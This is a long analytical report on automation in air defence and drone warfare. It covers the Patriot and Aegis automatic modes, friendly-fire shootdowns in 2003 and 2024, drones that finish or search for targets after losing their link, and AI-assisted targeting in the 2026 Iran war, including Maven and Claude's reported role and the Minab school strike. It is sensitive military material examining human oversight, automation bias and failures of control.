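The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. It changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile intercept is too fast and complex for a person to control each step.

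Aegis does a similar job on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Its crew can control each shot or let the system fire by itself at tracks that meet preset criteria such as speed, height and direction. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a critical survey of automated air defence, notes that crews must deliberately switch such systems to automatic, and that even then the systems work only within set parameters. The commander therefore makes much of the decision before any target appears.

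Commanders also issue weapons control orders, which specify what a crew may shoot at in any mode. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A headquarters might order "tight" while its bombers are returning and "free" once they have landed. A battery that loses contact between the two orders could keep following "tight" after the bombers have landed.

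These orders depend on correct classification. An aircraft whose identification equipment has failed should be fairly safe under "tight" but is in danger under "free". But if the computer classifies it as a missile heading for the battery, the crew can fire in self-defence even under "hold".

### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

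The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight towards it. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The crew therefore lacked the wider picture of the air traffic around it. The inquiry thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

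The battery could send the encrypted IFF (identification) signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The inquiry thought the missing links to headquarters might have made these codes harder to obtain. The codes might not have saved this aircraft. The Tornado did not respond in Mode 4, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display, and such a failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well. The inquiry still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more probable.

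The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they drew on the many types in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry called for much tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew had also been trained on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones, with little attention to false alarms, and had been taught to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

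There were also mistakes outside the battery. Whoever wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the batteries' positions into account. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not follow it without knowing that their IFF had failed.

| What went wrong | Planning question | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The battery classified the track without a wider air picture | Location | Sharing tracks with headquarters or neighbouring units |
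| The return route ignored the batteries' positions | Location | Planning routes and battery sites together |
| Communications equipment was still in transit | Prepositioning | Holding back the battery's authority to fire until the equipment arrived |
| Mode 1 codes were not loaded | Prepositioning | Delivering the codes by hand |
| Missile criteria and training were generic | Prepositioning | Criteria and drills based on Iraqi weapons |
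| The rules allowed self-defence fire on a weak classification | Delegation | Requiring a second source, or a short wait |
| Doctrine favoured early fire and trust in the system | Delegation | Practice in rejecting false alarms |

The suggested remedies are partly inferences from the findings. The battery's processing was in the right place, since its radar and computer worked without headquarters. But it lacked information from elsewhere, and the rules gave it the same authority to fire as a battery that had that information. A rule requiring a second source would probably have saved the Tornado, but a real anti-radiation missile might have hit the battery while the crew was seeking confirmation.

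### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Later in March, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. This time a human pilot mistook a friendly battery for an enemy one. The mistake could have been fatal, but nobody died.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley says the aim was apparently to give commanders a second look at each target.

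In early April the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference involving the radar. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

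Better communications might not have prevented this, because the director's order reached the batteries and they obeyed it. He either did not know which mode they were in or forgot. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this was unfair and accused the board of judging in hindsight. He believed the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

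The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, examined all three incidents. It found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks in the way people assumed they did. Finally, it criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, whereas this war had nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights.

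### How much to trust the machine

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because the machine has given no warning. The Tornado incident is weaker evidence of this bias than it may seem. The crew accepted a wrong classification, but it had no conflicting information to ignore, because its one independent check, the IFF signal, appeared to confirm the classification.

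The Army's habits before the war are better evidence. Hawley had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, and he argues that success in the first Gulf War made the Army complacent. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator who spends months watching a computer classify tracks correctly gets little practice in catching its mistakes. Hawley is partly defending his own advice, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

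Experiments could measure the effect more directly. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes operational settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also interpret a 2024 review of many experiments as showing that people working with AI can outperform people alone, but only while they actively check its output.

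The range of 60 to 80 per cent is second-hand and hard to apply to an air defence crew. It also does not account for how often people would have made the same mistakes without the machine. In an invented example, 100 operators each judge 20 tracks, five of which are friendly aircraft that resemble missiles. Half the operators have a computer aid that wrongly labels all five as missiles. If the aided group fires at 70 per cent of these aircraft and the unaided group at 45 per cent, the aid accounts for 25 percentage points and the difficulty of the task for the other 45. The experimenters would also have to count the real missiles each group stopped, because an aid that causes some wrong shots may prevent more missile hits.

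How far operators should trust an alarm also depends on how many real missiles there are. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. If there were two million observations and the computer mistook one in 100,000 for a missile, it would raise 20 false alarms. Only 31 per cent of alarms would then be genuine if there were nine real missiles, compared with 96 per cent if there were 500. An operator who believed every alarm would usually be wrong in the first case and right in the second, even though the computer was equally accurate in both.

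The real batteries did better than this example. They fired at two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, so about one engagement in five was a mistake.

### USS Gettysburg

A warship's captain can make the same kind of mistake without an automatic mode. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both jets had been attacking the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, or supporting those attacks. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's team had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which treats the shooting as the captain's decision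 and calls it wrong given the information he had.

For weeks, Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had shown repeated faults. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down from about 6 pm to just after 9 pm, more than two hours before the shots. But the crew on watch believed that both systems were working. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and someone had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

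The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and it took no part in planning that day's attack. Its radar coverage had been reduced until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems too.

Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have stopped the second. But a third jet was also targeted, and nobody could be sure the firing was over.

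The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. Officers who briefed TWZ said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. They also said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

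The comparison with 2003 suggests that putting a person back in charge of each shot would not be enough to prevent friendly fire. The Defense Science Board had recommended more operator control of Patriot, and the Gettysburg's captain had that kind of control. As with the Tornado, friendly aircraft did not show up as friendly, and the people deciding whether to fire had incomplete information. The Gettysburg's crew also wrongly believed that its IFF was working, which a prominent fault warning might have corrected.

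Other recent cases also involve human judgement. In February 2024 a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two missiles at an American drone its crew could not identify, and both missed because of a technical fault, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down an F/A-18 Fighter Over the Red Sea* (2024). On 2 March 2026, during the Iran war, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, though all six crew survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the generally accepted culprit, but Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot probably shot them down. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported in September that US congressional researchers listed all three as friendly-fire losses. That listing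 does not settle who fired, so the case should not count as a failure of automatic defence.

### Seconds to object

*Meaning-less Human Control* questions whether operators have enough time to control close-in weapons, the short-range guns and missiles that form a last line of defence. Armed forces often describe automatic air defence as being under human control because an operator can stop it, but several close-in weapons reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. An operator who needs two seconds to notice the alarm, five to check another display and one to press a button would be too late to stop the weapon from firing.

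More time helps only if operators can use it to learn something. Otherwise they can only agree with the screen or overrule it on instinct, which gives them very little control over the shot. The battery would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if its crew could have spent their minute checking the wider air picture, but the equipment for that was still in transit. In April, the battalion director had a working link and the authority to stop the shot, but he misunderstood what his order would do.

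The commander who switches on the automatic mode has more. He or she can decide where and when it operates and which tracks it may engage, with time to consult others. This control is real as long as the conditions stay close to those the commander expected. It weakens when friendly aircraft take an unexpected route or their IFF fails, and a last-second veto is a poor substitute for changing the settings. (A later section covers human review of planned strikes, where there is usually more time.)

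Defenders of automatic modes reply that slower modes also get people killed. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired to defend itself. Fourteen months later the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, believing they were under attack, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. If a navy responds only to the Stark attack by making its crews quicker to fire, it raises the risk of shooting down another airliner. If it responds only to the Vincennes shootdown by making them slower to fire, it raises the risk that a ship will be hit without defending itself.

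Patriot's record in 2003 partly supports the defenders. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports doubts from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than Scuds, and that Patriot could not cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but noted that their short range and the need to intercept them high up, in case they carried chemical warheads, made the task harder.

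Nobody has shown how many of the nine missiles would have got through in semi-automatic mode, so the lives that automation saved cannot be compared with the three aircrew it helped to kill. Semi-automatic mode would fail if approval took longer than the time the battery has to decide. In the earlier example that time is 17.5 seconds, so a ten-second approval would leave time to intercept the missile but a 20-second one would not.

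A commander could therefore allow automatic fire only at tracks on paths that no aircraft can fly, and require approval for the rest. Safe return corridors, which the Defense Science Board recommended, would further reduce the danger to friendly aircraft. These limits would probably have saved the Tornado, but they would also slow the response to a real anti-radiation missile. They would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile. A display in the battalion's control station might have saved it by showing which batteries would fire as soon as their launchers were ready.

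## Drones that finish an attack after losing their operator

Terminal guidance lets software on an attack drone steer the last part of the flight, so the drone can continue its attack after losing the link to its pilot. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts that link before impact. An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone then falls to the ground or flies straight on, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024). The pilot may be many kilometres from the drone, whereas a Patriot crew sits near its launchers and can stop a mistaken shot if it notices the error in time.

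Kakissis watched a test of one such system in a field outside Kyiv (*Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, 2026). The pilot flew the drone by video until he found the target, an old car that an employee of the manufacturer was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car on his screen. Once the software locked on, he put down his controls and the drone flew itself to the car.

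The pilot finds the target and decides to attack it. The software only has to track the target in the camera image and steer towards it, usually over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Many Russian jammers protect a single vehicle or position and reach only 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who locks on from farther away may not need the signal again.

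Links also fail without jamming. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons learned for Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, told Business Insider that a steep dive can make a drone's Starlink antenna lose the satellite. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. A truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour moves 20 to 30 metres in that time, but onboard software can follow it without that delay.

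Kaluderovic writes that some of the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones lock on by camera and then deliberately cut the radio link, so that there is no link to jam. She cites a press article and gives no results. A human operator controls other interceptors throughout. Magyar Nemzet's *Pillanatok alatt változik a front* (2026) describes an operator in a Ukrainian air defence unit steering one remotely.

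Cutting the link means nobody can call off the attack, even if the signal would have held. This matters less when the target is an unmanned aircraft, because there is no crew to kill by mistake, though the interceptor could still hit a friendly drone. Russia is also trying to keep its links working. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has fitted long-range attack drones with cameras and mesh networks for precise strikes on Kyiv.

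### Where the 80 per cent came from

Supporters of terminal guidance often say that it raises a drone's hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures come from Bondar's March 2025 report. She interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers, and writes that several from different organisations agreed the figures were correct. She describes no trial and publishes no strike records. Some interviewees also worked for companies that sell the equipment.

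Eight months earlier, a Ukrainian official had forecast a similar figure. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, a government programme for defence start-ups, told Reuters in July 2024 that AI-operated FPV drones could hit their targets about 80 per cent of the time. The Christian Science Monitor still described this as a prediction that November. In 2026 The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* called the effect "already measurable", but its figures came from the same CSIS interviews.

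The hit rate without terminal guidance also depends on the pilot. Makarchuk put it at 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 for new pilots. Bondar gives 10 to 15 per cent for most missions with cheap FPV drones and 30 to 50 for highly skilled operators. If one hit is enough, a pilot with a 12 per cent hit rate needs about eight drones per target on average, and one with a 40 per cent rate needs two and a half. If terminal guidance raised both rates to 75 per cent, each pilot would need about 1.3. It would therefore help a beginner far more than an expert, which fits Bondar's finding that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

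It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 45 hit. The hit rate is 75 per cent if attempts are counted from lock-on, but 45 per cent if they are counted from launch. Bondar's interviewees also used "hit" loosely, to mean landing within a "reasonable radius". A drone may reach a tank without striking a part where it would do serious damage.

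Breaking Defense used the figures to suggest that giving AI guidance to half of Ukraine's drones would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That is too high even if the hit rates are right. Two million unguided drones with a 15 per cent hit rate would score 300,000 hits. If half had guidance and a 75 per cent hit rate, the total would be 900,000, three times as many.

Ukraine was still far from that share. Bondar could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, though she thought the true number might be much higher. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using the drone that Kakissis saw, made by a company called The Fourth Law. Zhluktenko called target lock "quite useful" and said that many drones had it. Neither account includes a hit rate. To measure one reliably, the same crews would have to attack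 similar targets under similar jamming, with and without the lock, and someone would have to count every launch.

### What can go wrong after the lock

The software can lose the target in fog, smoke or darkness, or when a target vehicle drives behind a building. It may then have nothing to steer towards, or lock onto a similar object nearby. Bondar lists bad weather, dense cities, camouflage and fast-moving targets among the difficulties.

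She is less clear about decoys. Her summary credits AI with countering them, but a later passage says that inflatable tanks and false guns confuse both the software and human operators. Both may be true at different times, since a model trained to recognize one decoy can fail against the next. If a pilot mistakes a decoy or a civilian car for a target in poor video, locking onto it does not correct the mistake.

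The scene can also change during the final approach. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last 1,000 metres and less than four to cover the last 100. In 36 seconds, a family could walk up to the truck, or its driver could get out with his hands raised. If the link still works, the pilot may see this and try to steer away. If the link has failed, the drone continues the attack, even though a decision that was reasonable half a minute earlier may no longer be.

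### What a drone should do without contact

Whoever programs a drone has to decide beforehand how it will behave when contact fails.

| Behaviour | What the onboard computer must do | Authority it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Find the way home, perhaps without satellite navigation | To fly back over friendly troops, possibly with a live warhead |
| Wait | Hold a position or circle, and track the remaining battery | To stay in the area, but not to attack |
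| Abort | Make the warhead safe and come down | To give up the mission and the drone |
| Continue to a chosen target | Keep hold of one object and steer towards it | To carry out an attack that a person has already decided on |
| Search for a new target | Navigate, detect objects, classify them and choose among them | To decide what to attack |

Returning can demand more computing than finishing an attack. A drone that has lost both its operator and satellite navigation has to compare the ground below with stored images to find its way back, while one that is already locked on needs only to keep the target in view. More computing does not always go with more authority, so a drone's technical sophistication is a poor guide to how dangerous it is to leave alone. (US policy has its own rule for lost communications, which a later section covers.)

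Searching for a new target is a much larger step than continuing to a chosen one because no person has looked at the object that the drone will attack. Suppose a drone searches a road carrying 200 vehicles, ten of them military. Its software recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for military. It would flag nine military vehicles and about four civilian ones. If it attacked whatever it flagged, three attacks in ten would hit civilians, even though the software was wrong about only one civilian vehicle in fifty. A pilot choosing the target would have had a chance to rule those vehicles out. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

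A recognised military vehicle may still be an unlawful target, for example if it is carrying prisoners or standing beside a crowded bus stop. A person selecting the target can at least consider this, and terminal guidance relies on that person having done so. The US definition of an autonomous weapon, given in the first section, also depends on who selects the target.

The technical step is much smaller, because the same camera and processor can be used both to finish an attack and to choose a target. Bondar found companies already testing software that picks out targets. One of them, ZIR System, was working toward a drone that could find and attack targets in a set zone without communications. An army could therefore move from finishing attacks to choosing targets through a software update, with no visible change to the drone.

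Human selection can also weaken gradually. In October 2026, RFE/RL published a quotation praising a system in which "you may not even see this target", but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. A pilot who approves a square without being able to see what is inside it has technically selected the target but added little judgement.

### The case for searching, and the case against

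Makarchuk said in 2024 that his programme already assumed pilots at the front would soon have no connection to their drones. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, concludes that without a dependable link, the only option is to make the drone intelligent enough to operate on its own.

This argument is stronger for terminal guidance than for searching. If the pilot can see the target before the link fails, the drone only needs to lock onto it. Searching helps when the link fails earlier, or when the target is too far away for anyone to find before launch. In those cases, the choice may be between a drone that searches and no attack.

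The shortage of people is a better argument for letting drones search for targets themselves, because terminal guidance does little to reduce the work of finding them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that a typical mission in which one FPV drone hits a target involves three to six people. Serhiy Kupriienko, whose company Swarmer sells software for controlling groups of drones, told Reuters that human pilots struggled with more than five drones at a time, whereas AI could handle hundreds. A human still had to approve strikes in his system. Pilots are also priority targets, so needing fewer of them near the front could save lives.

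A drone that searches alone may harm people a pilot would have spared. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone could develop an error while flying 200 kilometres by itself and endanger friendly forces or civilians. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN that such a drone compares pictures with stored examples but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

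Surrender is especially difficult to recognise from a picture. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered, but only the position of his hands or a piece of white cloth may distinguish him from one who is fighting. President Zelensky announced in 2026 that Ukraine had captured a position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians there had surrendered, according to The Decoder. Surrendering to a machine can work if a person is watching through its cameras, but software trained only to recognise infantry might still attack.

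A drone without a link also cannot receive an order to stop if a ceasefire begins or friendly troops move into the area. Faulty software shared by a thousand searching drones could repeat an error across the front before anyone noticed, whereas a pilot makes one mistake at a time.

### Limits of place, time and target type

Limits can change this calculation. On a military road near the front, 190 of the 200 vehicles might be military. The same software would flag an average of 171 of those and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about one attack in a thousand, rather than three in ten, would hit civilians.

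*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly contrasts the constrained settings of air defence with ground fighting or cities. It accepts that the military case for autonomy is serious, but warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained software will behave in conditions unlike its training. A geographic limit also works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. A drone that has drifted off course without satellite navigation may search the wrong road while its computer places it inside the permitted zone.

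Time limits reduce the chance that the scene will change. If civilians enter an area at random, on average once an hour, the chance that any arrive is about 1 per cent during a 36-second approach and 39 per cent during a 30-minute search. A commander might therefore accept a short search over a place that someone has just observed, but not a long one.

Limiting the types of target a drone can attack helps most when those targets are inherently military. "Tanks" and "air defence radars" are safer categories than "vehicles", and "people" is the most dangerous because people can surrender or be civilians. If a drone limited to tanks attacks an inflatable decoy, its owner usually loses only the drone. But the safest categories may not be the most useful. Ukraine's mid-range drones have been hunting supply vehicles on roads in occupied territory, where Ukrainian civilians also drive, and an army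 truck can look much like a farmer's.

The case for letting a drone search for a target after losing its operator is therefore strongest for interceptors in airspace cleared of friendly and civilian aircraft, and for brief searches for armour in an area that civilians have left. It is weak for trucks on an open highway and even weaker for individual people.

### What Ukraine and Russia had fielded by late 2026

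Reports conflict about the Hornet, a strike drone that Ukraine uses well behind Russian lines. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) relays a BBC report in which Nick Brown of Janes said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a "rough target area" more than 100 miles away. AI would then direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". By this account, the Hornet searches for targets, but it is unclear whether a person approves each attack.

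Zhluktenko described the Hornet as having an operator connected through Starlink, and target lock for when the connection drops. He said that all the systems on the battlefield still had a human in the loop. He is closer to the fighting than Brown, but he serves in an army that has reason to reassure the public. Both accounts could be true if the software finds vehicles and an operator chooses among them while the link works. Neither account makes clear what a Hornet may do if the link fails before the operator has chosen a target.

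Other mid-range drones still have human pilots. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* describes crews launching Zozulia drones in August 2026 and operators elsewhere in Ukraine then controlling them by satellite internet. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told Kakissis that the image-recognition tools in his company's drones could allow a drone "to choose a target autonomously", but later described drones making their own decisions about targets as "some years in the future". He may have meant that the software can pick out an object but that nobody yet lets it decide to attack.

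The evidence on Russia is thinner. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with its V2U drone, which they call fully autonomous. Later, while urging the United States to experiment faster, they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The inconsistency may be partly a matter of definition. They expect a truly autonomous drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike, so the V2U could pick its own targets and still fall short. They do not describe a specific strike in which it picked its own target.

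Russia has therefore probably used drones that can choose their own targets, and Ukraine may have too. But none of these sources documents an attack in which software chose the target without human approval. Proving that one occurred would require something like a flight record showing that the link had failed before the target came into view.

The rules for using such weapons are developing more slowly. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an Atlantic Council report on the US military, finds that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing practices and training that troops need to trust it near the front. Daniels wants the military to settle who has authority over an AI system throughout its life, and to test the system in battlefield conditions that were not in its training. Companies that work on military AI helped to pay for the report, though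 the extra testing it recommends would slow some of their sales.

Testers would need about 300 attacks in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that a drone that searches for a target would hit the wrong object in fewer than one attack in a hundred. The result would apply only to the model and conditions tested. If engineers sent out a new model every two weeks, as in the update cycle described earlier, they would have to repeat the 300 attacks each time or accept that nobody knew the error rate of the drones in use.

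## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war: human approval at high tempo

People could approve strikes more easily in the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than when a drone loses its link and attacks on its own. Nobody has reported that headquarters lost its links on the first day, and many of the targets were buildings that analysts had listed years earlier. Officials say that people made the final decisions after software had done much of the preparation. On the campaign's first morning, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

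### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-supported software for intelligence, targeting and command. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Stanley told Congress that models that could detect objects in video were not enough while analysts still worked with PowerPoint slides and eight unconnected screens. Palantir's Maven software puts that work in one program.

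Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging. Maven can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, including the munitions and fuel. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for it. On the first day of the war, Maven and Claude proposed targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Hvylya. Senior officials also said that Maven helped choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

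Staff then review each target in shared workflows. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that systems of this kind can also write the order to the firing unit and send it in the correct format (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Public accounts of the Iran campaign do not explain how Maven recorded who had checked a target or what they had looked at.

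Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, wrote on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate on 30 April that AI would not make lethal decisions, but would not say directly whether that would always be the case, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part in the targeting process.

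Cooper's promise covers only the last step. If software ranks 3,000 candidates and a commander approves the top 1,000, a person has approved every strike, but the software has strongly influenced which sites the commander considered. It is hard to establish how much influence software had in Iran. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and Al-Monitor (2026) could only assume that it had played a central part. Stanley made strong claims for Maven in testimony in May but did not give an error rate.

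### Where the figures came from

The best-known figure is 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported it on 5 March, along with Cooper's description of the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The count appears to come from the US military, and it does not show that AI found 1,000 targets in a day.

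CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison, in which the United States managed slightly more than half as much in 2003 without Maven. "Tenfold" may describe what a staff of a given size can do. The pace was not unique either. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks harm in conflicts, notes that the Israeli military claimed 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours in September 2024, though Israel has its own AI targeting software.

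The claim of a turnaround under four hours has a weaker basis. A Fox News opinion article reports that Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about 1,000 targets a day at that speed. The article does not specify when the four hours start or finish.

The rate of 1,000 targets a day did not last. American aircraft hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. If 1,000 of those were hit on the first day, the rate over the next 76 hours was about 315 a day. After three weeks, the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

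Officials have also described several different kinds of speed in similar words.

| Claim | Who made it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under four hours | Montgomery, second-hand | "Turnaround", not defined |
| Days into seconds | Stanley; Cooper said much the same | "Targeting timelines" or "processes", not defined |
| Weeks to hours | Stanley | Synchronising targeting across Central Command |
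| Hours to several minutes | Officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times | Preparing lists of proposed targets |
| Two or three hours to three minutes | An Army officer quoted by CBS News | One decision in an exercise in Morocco, with a person approving the target |

None of these is the time that a person spent checking whether a target was what the database said it was.

Most of the first day's targets were probably on lists drawn up before the war. Central Command keeps a list that the United States has compiled over decades, and according to Albergotti the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) referred to "preselected lists of targets" in the opening strikes. But the Pentagon has not published a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 1,000 targets came from the older lists and how many from new intelligence.

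Planners had years to check old target entries, and a high rate of strikes on the day did not shorten that time, but staff who find a missile launcher on the move may have only minutes. In the last days of February, planners lost much of the advantage they had with old entries because the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault and left Central Command little time to finalise its targets, according to the Los Angeles Times.

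### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, stood on land that had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. The attack came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The bombing of Tehran began at about 9.40 am, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), and teachers telephoned parents to fetch their children. Some children were still waiting to go home when the first missile struck. Witness and press accounts collected by Airwars (2026) place that strike between about 11.15 and 11.30, with a second soon afterwards.

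Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at between 157 and 168. Iranian state media used the higher number for weeks. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered it to 156, including a six-month-old foetus. He works for a government that used the deaths in its propaganda, but he revised the toll downwards, and his count differs by only one from the number of names Airwars compiled from many sources. Figures of 170 or more, which still appear in the press, therefore look too high.

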